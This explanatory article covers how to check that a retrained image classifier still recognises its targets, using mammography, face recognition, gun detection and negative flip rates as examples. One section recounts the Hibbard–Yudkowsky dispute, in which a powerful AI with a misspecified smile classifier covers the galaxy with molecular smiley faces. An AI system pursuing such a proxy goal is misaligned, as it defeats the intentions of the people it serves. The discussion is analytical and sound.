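# Whether a trained classifier still recognises its targets after retraining

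## What does it mean to say that a trained classifier works?

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. Hospitals run classifiers on mammograms to find tumours, car makers run them on camera frames to find pedestrians and road signs, and police forces run related programs on photographs to find a face. The things that developers want a classifier to recognise are its targets, and usually far more inputs lack a target than contain one. Once a classifier is in use, developers usually collect new data, train it further and replace the old version, often because the new one scores better on average. But the new version may still miss tumours that the old one found, or report harmless shadows that the old one rejected. A higher score therefore doesn't show that a retrained classifier still recognises its targets, and checking whether it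 does requires first defining what it means for the classifier to work.

### From an input to a decision

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. One frame from an HD camera has 1920 × 1080 pixels with three colour values each, a little over six million numbers. The classifier is a function h that takes this list, normally after some shrinking, and returns a score for each class. In most current systems h is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear steps in between. Its output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

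In supervised learning, people first attach the right answer, or label, to each of many examples. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe the task as taking pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) of inputs and labels, assuming that some unknown function f produced the labels, and looking for a function h that approximates f. A loss function measures how far the outputs of h are from the labels, and the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights of h to reduce the loss. The labelled examples take the place of a written specification of, for example, what a tumour looks like.

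To turn a classifier's scores into decisions, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the system reports a target. One commercial mammography program scores each examination from 0 to 100. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) calculated that the best threshold across their whole sample was 23. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women.

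Developers measure how good the decisions are by running the classifier on a test set of labelled examples that were not used in training. They need separate examples because a network can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones. Paterson and colleagues ask for three separate collections of data. Developers train and tune on development data, compare candidate models on internal test data, and use verification data only to test a model they already consider fit for release. The verification data must stay independent of development. This third collection is needed because picking the best of fifty candidates by their internal test scores mildly fits the choice to the internal test data, so the winner's score will tend to be too high. The verification data should also lean towards hard but realistic cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light.

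### Four numbers, and why accuracy is the least useful

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the classifier reports, and specificity is the share of non-targets that it rejects. Precision is the share of its reports that are real targets. These four measures can differ widely when targets are rare.

If 100 of 100,000 inputs are real targets, a classifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% finds 95 targets and misses 5. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 99,900 inputs, or 999 times, so only about one in twelve of its reports is real. If retraining lowers specificity to 98%, the false alarms double to 1,998, but accuracy falls by only one point, which looks like noise on a chart.

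| Version | Targets found | Targets missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: sensitivity 95%, specificity 99% | 95 | 5 | 999 | 99.00% | 8.7% |
| Retrained: sensitivity 95%, specificity 98% | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 98.00% | 4.5% |
| Retrained: sensitivity 50%, specificity 99.1% | 50 | 50 | 899 | 99.05% | 5.3% |
| A program that never reports anything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.90% | none |

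The version in the third row is more worrying. It misses ten times as many targets as the original, yet its accuracy is slightly higher. Every error counts equally towards accuracy, and this version misses 45 more targets but raises 100 fewer false alarms.

Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem, but they depend on what the test set counts as a target. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on the examinations of 115,973 women from five British screening services. When they counted any cancer found within 39 months as a target, including those found between screens or at the next screen, the system's sensitivity was 54%. It was 91% when they counted only the cancers that the original screening had found. The model and its threshold were the same in both cases,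 and specificity hardly changed (94.3% and 94.1%). Two versions of a classifier can therefore be compared only if they are tested using the same definition of a target.

Sensitivity also depends on the threshold, so a sensitivity figure alone can mean very little. British police use a face-recognition program to search a database of about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test reports that, if the right person was in the database, the program returned the match in over 99% of searches "at the operational setting". Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the Home Office would not disclose that threshold. They also report that police chiefs raised the system's threshold after learning that false matches fell disproportionately on women, Black people and people aged 40 and under.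 The share of searches that returned any possible match dropped from 56% to 14%, forces complained of lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the next month. We can't tell how many of the lost results were true matches without knowing the sensitivity and false-match rate at both thresholds.

### What people call an update

Strictly speaking, retraining is any further training that changes a deployed classifier's weights, and an update replaces the model in use with a new one. In practice, people use "update" for at least six different changes.

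| Change | What differs afterwards | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New weights from scratch | Every weight | The network's design, often most of the data |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, starting from their old values | The network's design |
| Added classes | The weights and the list of possible answers | Most of the network's design |
| New architecture | The design and all the weights | At most the training data |
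| Moved threshold | The cut-off | The weights and every score |
| New input equipment | The inputs | The weights and the threshold |

Training from scratch involves chance, typically in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same recipe on the same data gives a different network each time. Fine-tuning starts from the old model's weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) writes the new weights as θ′ = θ + u, where θ is the old weights and u is the change. Developers like fine-tuning because it takes fewer resources. Paterson and colleagues imagine a team that builds a road-sign detector for a car by starting from the weights of one built for an autonomous truck. The team assumes that the two vehicles meet similar scenes, and that assumption needs its own support.

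Adding classes disrupts the old weights more. In a toy demonstration, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues train a small model on clusters of coloured points, two classes at a time, and after ordinary training on each new pair, the model can no longer classify the earlier ones. With a new architecture, the formula does not apply, because the old and new weights no longer correspond one to one.

Moving the threshold has much more predictable effects than any of these changes. Raising it can only remove reports and lowering it can only add them, so anyone with the old scores can list in advance every answer that will change. Retraining can find new targets while dropping old ones.

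Sometimes a threshold has to move because the world did. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently alongside human readers at two London screening services in 2023, with a threshold that they had set on data from 2016, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team adjusted the threshold, the system's rates came down to 6.7% and 10%. The scores themselves still ranked cancers above healthy breasts about as well as they had on the old data. The cut-off was in the wrong place. (The mix of women also varied from week to week, so the adjustment may not account for the whole drop.)

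New equipment can have a similar effect even when the software is unchanged. Blum and colleagues applied one mammography program, with the same threshold of 23, to 22,673 Swiss examinations from three makes of machine. On Siemens machines sensitivity was 90.5% and specificity 76.9%. On Philips machines they were 65.7% and 95.4%. The Philips sensitivity rests on only 35 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 81%, but Philips images also scored about ten points lower on average than the others after adjustment for age, breast density and medical history. An executive at iCAD, the vendor, said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The best thresholds were 37 for Siemens, 16 for Philips and 30 for GE. Even with its own threshold, the program found only 77% of the cancers on the Philips machines. Changing the threshold can correct a shift in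 the scores, but it can't help if the scores no longer separate cancers from healthy tissue as well. When performance falls after an update, it is therefore worth checking the imaging equipment and the threshold before blaming the new weights.

### What assurance adds to a test score

A test score measures how often a model was right on certain examples. Engineers deciding whether to put the model in a car or an aircraft want something more, which they call assurance. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, repeats the standard definition of an assurance case as an auditable document that makes a convincing argument for a claim, based on tangible evidence, in a given context. When the claim is about safety, the document is called a safety case. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses "learning assurance" to mean the work of showing that developers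 have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the resulting component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance and handles new and varied inputs.

So a classifier needs a requirement that comes from somewhere other than the test set. Paterson and colleagues derive one for detecting stop signs. They start with the harm (a car that runs a stop sign may hit something) and ask how many missed signs per thousand miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then use the number of signs on the road, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to work out that the detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. A second requirement keeps false detections below 1% per frame, because a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind.

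These are the same two percentages as in the worked example. At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in under six seconds, which is about 170 frames at 30 frames a second, so the detector may miss a sign in eight or nine of them and still leave the car plenty of chances to stop. A detector that found 95% of signs in every frame and never found the other 5% would get the same score on a pooled test of frames, but the car would drive through one stop sign in twenty. A false detection rate of 1% per frame allows up to 18 false detections a minute at that frame rate, which is tolerable only if the downstream software requires detections in several frames before it brakes.

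The argument also has to state the conditions under which the evidence holds. In the stop-sign case, these conditions include the range of rain, fog, glare and damage to signs, the type of camera, and the country. The example uses images from Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads do not have. Paterson and colleagues state that the arguments in a safety case are valid only while its stated context holds.

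### Why the evidence stays with the old weights

The weights are part of that context. A test result describes one function h, and retraining produces another. Paterson and colleagues expect developers to train many candidates for the stop-sign detector and remark that "each model is distinct"; several may meet both requirements yet differ in their balance of missed signs and false detections.

If a training recipe has given 99% accuracy ten times in a row on similar data, it is reasonable to expect about 99% from the eleventh run. But this inference is only about the recipe's average accuracy. It does not show which inputs the eleventh model will get wrong, and those may include some that the model now in use gets right (called negative flips in the technical literature).

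Recent literature on assurance mostly takes the strict view. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots and other machines that act in the physical world, holds that evidence for one configuration cannot be presumed valid after a material change. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contrast aircraft software, which is frozen after certification, with AI systems, where fine-tuning, retraining and new data "invalidate static evidence". Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that an updated model in a safety-critical setting needs a complete re-evaluation unless a guarantee was obtained in advance. They add that re-evaluation is often impractical because it costs too much, takes too long or requires data that developers can no longer get.

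The size of a change u in the weights alone does not settle whether the change is "material". A small u may leave every decision as it was, or it may move a few inputs that lay close to the threshold to the other side. Some further argument has to connect the old evidence to the new weights, such as a fresh test, a case-by-case comparison of the two versions, or a proof that changes within certain limits do no harm.

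Two problems remain, and they need different evidence. The first is whether the classifier learned to recognise the target or only something that accompanies it in the test set. Testing this requires new kinds of input in which the target appears without its usual companions, or they appear without it. The second is whether a classifier that does recognise the target still does so after the next training run, which requires comparing the old and new versions on the same inputs. Perfect agreement between versions would not settle the first problem. If the old model was responding to a hospital's marking on the film instead of the tumour, a new model that gives the same answer on every image has the same fault.

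## How can one tell whether a classifier has learned its target or something that resembles it?

Engineers call it shortcut learning when a classifier relies on something that merely accompanies its target, such as a hospital's marking on an X-ray. A related fault is over-generalisation, in which the classifier accepts inputs that only resemble the target. The two often occur together. For example, a detector that has in effect learned "dark thing at the end of an outstretched arm" instead of "gun" will miss a gun lying on a bench and report an outstretched umbrella as a gun.

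### Many rules fit the same examples

Imagine a very small gun detector that receives only two facts about each camera frame. Let a = 1 if some object in the frame has the shape of a gun, and b = 1 if somebody's hand is gripping something the way people grip guns; otherwise each is 0. The detector computes

score = w₁a + w₂b

and reports a gun when the score is above 0.5. Suppose that in the training frames every gun is in somebody's hand and nobody grips anything else that way, so a and b are always equal. Training aims for a score of 1 when there is a gun and 0 when there isn't. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 achieve this perfectly, and they will also get 100% on test frames from the same source. Then a student holds a bag of crisps in that grip. Now a = 0 and b = 1, so the score is w₂, and nothing in the data determined w₂.

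The random starting weights determined whether the detector reports the crisps. Because a and b are equal in every training frame, gradient descent (the usual training algorithm) changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays constant. The finished detector reports the crisps if w₂ started out larger than w₁, and doesn't if w₂ started out smaller. Two developers could run the same code on the same data, both get a perfect score, and ship detectors that disagree about every bag of crisps held like a gun.

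In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that full-sized networks behave similarly. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. To detect this, they trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. After confirming that the ordinary test scores were nearly identical, they ran the models on stress tests, which are test sets that differ from the training data in some chosen way.

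For photographs they used ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday images. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, from scratch. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on some 300 million images. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which applies blur, pixelation and similar damage to the ordinary test images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings and positions.

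| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

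The averages fall, which was no surprise in 2020. The more interesting numbers are in brackets. On pixelated images the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much as on ordinary ones, and a copy's rank on the ordinary test gave no reliable clue to its rank on the damaged images. On ObjectNet the spread in accuracy was small in absolute terms, but averages can hide a lot. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, against 25% of ordinary images from the same classes. (Both copies were usually wrong on ObjectNet, so many of these disagreements are between two wrong answers.)

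The medical results support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on 287 pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' results varied more on these pictures than on the ordinary test set, and the difference was larger than sampling noise would easily explain. With ten copies of a skin-condition classifier, the extra variation between skin types was mostly consistent with noise, except for one type (p = 0.03), and they describe that analysis as exploratory.

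Later work narrowed the claim. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared a wide range of models and found that those with higher ordinary accuracy also did better on many shifted test sets, and that the relationship was fairly regular. A large gain in ordinary accuracy is therefore decent evidence of gains on shifted data. But ordinary accuracy is uninformative when models have practically the same score, which is usually the case when a developer is choosing between candidates for an update.

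### Tanks and ink

The best-known story about shortcut learning is probably false. In it, researchers train a neural network to spot tanks half hidden among trees. The network does this perfectly, but fails completely on new photographs taken in the same woods. Somebody then notices that all the training pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. In *Detecting Tanks*, the blogger jefftk tracked down an early printed version, which already calls the story a "legend" and gives no source. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern compared many variants and concluded that the events probably never happened. Even so, photographing the same woods on a different day is the right way to test such a classifier.

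Doctors often draw on the skin with surgical ink around a lesion that they suspect is cancerous, and the ink then appears in the photographs used to train a classifier. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues of a skin-lesion network that relied strongly on these markings. A classifier that ignored the ink would have scored worse on that data, because the ink reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on things that no photograph shows. But the ink is no help when the classifier is supposed to assess a lesion before a doctor has judged it.

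The ink case therefore has a different cause from the toy gun detector's failure and needs a different fix. Relying on the ink improves performance on the training data, so every copy of the network should learn to do it, and the remedy is different data. For the gun detector, the shape and the grip fit the training data equally well, so copies will differ, and a developer might test several and keep a good one. A single failed network would not show which cause applies, but training five or ten copies and running them all on the same stress test often will. If they all fail in the same way, the data are probably the cause, whereas if their results vary, the training procedure does not determine which feature a network learns.

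### Smiling faces

A similar question was behind an early dispute in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed building machines that would learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and using that recognition to reinforce their behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a powerful enough machine of this kind might cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, since its classifier might count them as smiles. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) quotes Hibbard's indignant reply that by the time anyone can build a superintelligent machine, its recognition of human expressions will be better than people's and "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures.

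Hibbard's reply confuses the ability to tell things apart with the ability to classify them as intended. A good enough system can tell a molecular smiley from a human face, but Yudkowsky's point was about whether the smiley should count as a smile. The smile of a person with severe facial burns also looks unlike the photographs in an ordinary training set, and most people would want it to count. A system can notice that both cases are unusual and still have no basis in its training examples for including the burned person's smile and excluding the smiley.

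The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that no training example separates the intended rule from its rivals. This is often true, though developers can sometimes add examples that do. The second is that training will not happen to favour the intended rule among those that fit the examples. *Are Magical Categories Relatively Simple?*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, defends the second assumption. "A happy person's expression" is a simple rule for humans because "happy" and "person" are basic concepts for us. For a learner without those concepts, something like "contains whatever sets off the smiley-face recogniser" may be simpler. Critics have answered that arguments of this kind rely on the number of possible wrong rules and give too little weight to which rules training actually finds. Neural networks could in principle fit their data in a vast number of absurd ways, but in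 practice they generalise far better than that number would suggest.

Experiments with ambiguous training data have since made this testable, at least for ordinary classifiers. In photographs of animals, shape and surface texture normally go together, so a classifier could learn to rely on either. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, made pictures in which the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", while the networks mostly answered "elephant". When the researchers retrained a network on images with randomly replaced textures, it relied much more on shape.

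D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model, from scratch and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are. Their scores on this task varied little, from 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between how strongly a model associated occupations with women and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

I think this shows Yudkowsky was right that a set of labelled smiles does not by itself determine what counts as a smile. His argument is much weaker as a forecast of which wrong rule a network will learn, since that depends on the network, the data and sometimes the seed. The smile argument also involves a powerful system searching for inputs that score highly, and such a search will find a classifier's mistakes even if they are extremely rare. Some classifiers do face deliberate attempts to fool them, such as passport photographs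 manufactured to fool face recognition, but nobody manufactures shadows on mammograms to fool a tumour detector.

### Testing on look-alikes

The most direct check is to collect look-alikes, which machine-learning engineers call hard negatives, and count how many the classifier accepts. They need their own test set because they are too rare in an ordinary one to affect the score much. If one non-target in a thousand is a look-alike, a classifier that accepts every look-alike can still have a specificity of 99.9%.

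The clearest example comes from face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing test in which developers submit programs that compare two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, applied the submitted programs to 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. Some were high-quality portraits from the Twins Days festivals, and the rest came from US travel and immigration checks. For each program, they set the threshold for declaring a match so that it would wrongly match one in 10,000 pairs of different people of the same sex in a general collection of police mugshots. At that threshold, five of the most accurate programs rejected only about two in a thousand genuine matches. The same five programs gave the following results on the festival portraits.

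| Photographs of two different people | Share that the programs wrongly matched |
| --- | --- |
| Same-sex pairs from the mugshot collection | 0.01% (fixed by the threshold) |
| Fraternal twins of different sex | 2.9% to 16.2% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78.3% to 84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |

Face recognition programs' false match rate for identical twins is nearly 10,000 times the rate for ordinary pairs. They reject only half a per cent of twin pairs, and Hanaoka and colleagues attribute those rejections to things like hats and twins who don't look much alike, which suggests little skill at telling twins apart. A handful of programs rejected identical twins more often, but they also failed to match two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a threshold high enough to separate twins would reject far too many genuine matches. Programs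 that did better on mugshots did no better on twins, so years of rising accuracy had not reduced this error.

The festival portraits seem to contain enough detail to tell twins apart. Hanaoka and colleagues mention an algorithm, patented from a 2004 filing, that could do this by skin texture, given about 120 pixels between the eyes. The portraits typically have around 800. But many networks shrink their input to save time, which removes details as fine as pores.

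Twins are still a problem for face recognition in 2026. In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, NIST's Patrick Grother (2026) said that face search now succeeds every time if the program is a recent leading one, the right person is in the database, and the photographs are genuine, good enough and not too old. Twins head the list of caveats, and NIST now has a separate benchmark for them. Although about 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins, a test made of random pairs from a large population will almost never contain a pair of siblings. A program can therefore do superbly on such a test and fail on nearly every pair of identical twins.

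How hard a negative is also depends on who is being compared. Grother reports results for one program at a threshold meant to give about 1 false match in 33,000. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in the same part of the world, the false match rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on the region. A single figure for "look-alikes" would average over this fifteenfold difference.

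A classifier that passes a test like this rejects the kinds of look-alikes in the test at roughly the measured rate. It may not reject other kinds, and the rate is less precise when the test contains fewer look-alikes. Wrong labels can also distort the rate. Some festival-goers received a new identity number in a later year, so a few of the "false matches" between supposed strangers were correct matches of the same person. Comparisons between two versions of a classifier can be misleading when they use hard negatives, which developers often collect by running the current model over an archive and saving its worst mistakes. The current model fails on all of these by construction, so almost any new model will look better on them, including one that has started to accept look-alikes that the current model rejects.

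### A bag of crisps

On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was eating Doritos while he waited with friends for a ride home from football practice. A gun detector made by Omnilert, which scans the schools' security camera feeds, flagged him. According to a lawsuit that he and three other teenagers filed in November 2026, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reported that the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. and that school safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, and more police arrived at 7:23. The teenagers allege that the officers came with guns drawn, made them kneel and handcuffed them.

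Much of what went wrong was human, and Maryland's Inspector General for Education recommended changes to the alert procedure and more staff training. But the inspector also gave figures that are relevant to the detector's accuracy. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that then reached the school district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same stream of alerts, fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 led to a necessary police call. That isn't the same as the false positive rate of more than 99% alleged in the lawsuit, because some of the other alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a second look.

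Even with that allowance, the 90% is hard to read as a probability. If it were one, about nine in ten alerts with that score would involve a gun. Either this alert scored far higher than most of those that reached the district, or the software's percentages are not the probability that a gun is present. The second explanation would not be unusual, because a network's confidence depends on the mix of images used to train and tune it, and real guns are much rarer in school car parks than in a gun detector's training set.

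Raising the threshold is the obvious remedy, but it can make a detector miss real guns, a problem Omnilert's critics have also noticed. In Nashville, a student injured in a fatal school shooting in January 2025 is suing the company because its detector allegedly failed to spot the gunman's handgun. Matthews notes that no court has established those allegations. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that a school which had agreed to help train another company's detector, Wi-AI, switched it off because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

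### Changing one thing at a time

The inspector general found that the crisp bag alone had not triggered the software's alert at Kenwood, and attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand. An Omnilert spokesperson pointed to the lighting on the bag. Both explanations are plausible, and a single frame isn't enough to decide between them. One could test them with a set of matched frames, filming the same student in the same place with either a replica gun or a bag of crisps, held either in a gun-like grip or loosely, and comparing the results with what each explanation predicts.

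| Frame | If the detector uses the object's shape | If it uses the grip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replica gun, gun-like grip | alert | alert |
| Replica gun, loose grip | alert | no alert |
| Crisps, gun-like grip | no alert | alert |
| Crisps, loose grip | no alert | no alert |

An ordinary test set consists almost entirely of frames like those in the top and bottom rows, where both rules give the same answer. A contrastive evaluation, as D'Amour and colleagues call it, starts from an input x and applies changes T₁, T₂ and so on to produce a matched set T₁(x), T₂(x), …. The tester then looks at each set separately. The classifier's answer should stay the same when a change doesn't affect the right answer (a different jacket, say), but it should change when the target is removed. An average over the whole test set can't show whether this happens, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

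This is stronger evidence than a hard-negative test, because it identifies a cause. If the alert appears and disappears with the grip while everything else stays fixed, the grip matters to this detector, at least in scenes like these. But passing the test rules out only the factors the testers varied. A tester who varied the grip, the object and the jacket would not discover that the detector also responds to reflections. Editing images instead of filming new ones can also leave faint traces, so a classifier may appear to respond to a pasted object when it is responding to the seam around it.

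### Things the classifier has never seen

A classifier with a fixed list of classes must divide its confidence among those classes. Most networks turn their raw scores s₁, …, sₙ into confidences that add up to one, using the formula pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)). A network trained only on cats and dogs will therefore label a fox as one or the other, possibly with great confidence. In an open-set test, the developers leave some classes out of training and check whether the system flags them as unknown. Out-of-distribution tests are broader and include any input from a source unlike the training data. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

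The value of testing a classifier on unfamiliar inputs depends almost entirely on how unfamiliar they are. A near out-of-distribution test of a mammography program might use, for example, a benign growth of a type missing from the training data. Whether the program flags a photograph of a bicycle shows almost nothing about how it would handle such a growth.

Detecting morphed passport photographs is a current example. A morph blends two people's faces and resembles both, so both people may be able to travel on one passport. Grother reports that programs which look for morphs in a single image can work well on the output of a morphing tool if they were trained on examples from that tool, but do not generalise to methods missing from their training data. They seem to have learned to recognise the traces that particular software leaves. Detection generalises better when the program can compare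 the suspect photograph with a live picture of the traveller, because it can then check whether the faces belong to the same person instead of looking for traces of editing.

Unfamiliar inputs can also produce false acceptances, even with tiny, blurred faces, which one would expect to get a low similarity score because there is so little in them to match. Grother shows a comparison involving an image of only 32 × 24 pixels in which two different people got a high score, and he advises keeping abnormal inputs away from the network altogether. A separate check on image quality can do that without requiring the network to detect unfamiliar inputs itself.

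A system passes an open-set test by flagging as unfamiliar the classes that its developers held back from training. It may still miss other new classes that it meets in use. Flagging a class also doesn't show that the system has learned what distinguishes that class from the ones it knows. A system may flag a fox because foxes are orange and its training animals were not, in which case it will also flag a ginger cat, even if it was trained on cats.

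### Looking at what the model relies on

The remaining approach is to inspect the model instead of collecting more answers from it. The simplest version covers one patch of an image at a time and records how far the score falls. Patches that lower the score a lot when covered appear as bright spots on a heat map. Other methods calculate a similar map from the network's weights, which is faster. If the bright spot on a mammogram lies on the hospital's tag in the corner, the developers have found that the classifier relies on the tag, which thousands of correct answers might never have revealed.

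A bright spot on the tumour does not establish that the network has learned to recognise tumours, because the map shows where the network is sensitive but not which property it uses there. A network that classifies animals by skin texture will produce a map that highlights the animal, just as one that uses shape would. Grey patches are also unusual in photographs, so part of the fall in the score may be a reaction to the patch itself. Some maps depend very little on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that several popular methods, which mostly traced the edges in the image, still produced much the same map.

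Inspection is more useful for finding a possible problem than for ruling one out, so it works best together with matched pairs. If the map highlights the hospital's tag, the developers can erase the tag from a few hundred films, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the scores change.

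## How many correct answers does a retrained classifier lose?

After developers retrain a classifier that has passed its tests on look-alikes and matched pairs, they can compare the old and new versions' answers to the same labelled cases, one by one. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse.

Take a test of 10,000 cases. The old model gets 9,000 right and the new one 9,200, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

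| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old model wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The 8,700 cases that both models get right count towards both accuracies, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Only the flips remain:

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate = 5% − 3% = 2 points.

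The negative flip rate (NFR) here is 3%, because 300 of the 10,000 cases are negative flips. Some studies divide instead by the 9,000 cases that the old model got right, which gives 3.3%. The less accurate the old model was, the more the two figures differ.

The two accuracies alone only loosely limit the negative flip rate (NFR), the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. With accuracies of 90% and 92% on 10,000 cases, the NFR would be zero if the new model kept all of the old model's correct answers and added 200. It would be 8% if all 800 of the new model's errors fell on cases that the old model got right.

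One way to judge where an update lies in that range is to ask what would happen if the two models' errors were unrelated. The new model would then get 8% of the old model's 9,000 correct cases wrong, which is 720 flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide the actual rate by this expected one:

relative NFR = NFR / ((1 − old error) × new error) = 0.03 / (0.9 × 0.08) ≈ 42%.

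So this update loses 42% as many correct answers as it would if the errors were unrelated. The relative NFR is useful for comparing updates on tests of different difficulty, since a model that makes few errors can't have many negative flips. The plain count matters more for deciding whether to release an update, because if the 300 cases are tumours, 300 patients are affected whatever the relative rate.

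### Forgetting and churn

Forgetting is a fall in average accuracy on earlier data after training on new data. If the 10,000 cases above were earlier data, there would be no forgetting, because accuracy on them went up. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) show that forgetting over a single update equals the NFR minus the positive flip rate. They give an example of two updates with the same forgetting, where one loses the correct answer on one case in ten and the other on three in ten.

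That formula holds only if the version being replaced was the best so far on the earlier data, because researchers usually measure forgetting from the best earlier version, whereas the NFR compares a model with its immediate predecessor. Ghiani and colleagues trained a network to tell 100 families of malware apart, adding ten families at a time. With one standard method for limiting forgetting, the worst forgetting figure was 30%, but the worst NFR was only 9.8%. Forgetting could not exceed the NFR if both figures compared the same two versions.

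Prediction churn is the share of cases on which the two versions give different answers. In the worked example, it includes all 800 flips and any of the 500 cases on which both versions were wrong but gave different answers, so churn is between 8% and 13%. With only two classes, two wrong answers to the same case must match, so churn equals the sum of the two flip rates.

Unlike the NFR, churn can be measured without labels. A hospital could compare two versions of a classifier on last month's mammograms before anyone knows which women have cancer. Churn is an upper limit on the NFR, but most of the changed answers might be corrections.

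### The same network, trained twice

Most later work takes its definition of the negative flip rate (NFR) from Yan and colleagues at Amazon, who tested updates on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They compared two copies of ResNet-152, a large image network, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the photographs correctly, but their predictions differed on 10.4% of them.

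Yan and colleagues halve this to get an NFR of 5.2%, or about 2,600 photographs. If the two copies are equally accurate, as many answers flip from right to wrong as from wrong to right. But halving also assumes that one copy was right whenever they disagreed. If both were wrong in some of those cases, the NFR was below 5.2%.

They counted flips directly for several other updates, all without any special measures to prevent them.

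| Update | Old error | New error | NFR | Relative NFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 trained again on the same data | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 30% |
| ResNet-18 replaced by the larger ResNet-50 | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 27% |
| ResNet-18 replaced by DenseNet-161, a different design | 30.24% | 22.86% | 4.03% | 25% |
| ResNet-50 with twice as many training images per class | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% | 24% |
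| ResNet-50 going from 500 to 1,000 classes | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% | 42% |

(For the doubled training set, the paper prints a relative NFR of 19%, but its own formula gives 24%.)

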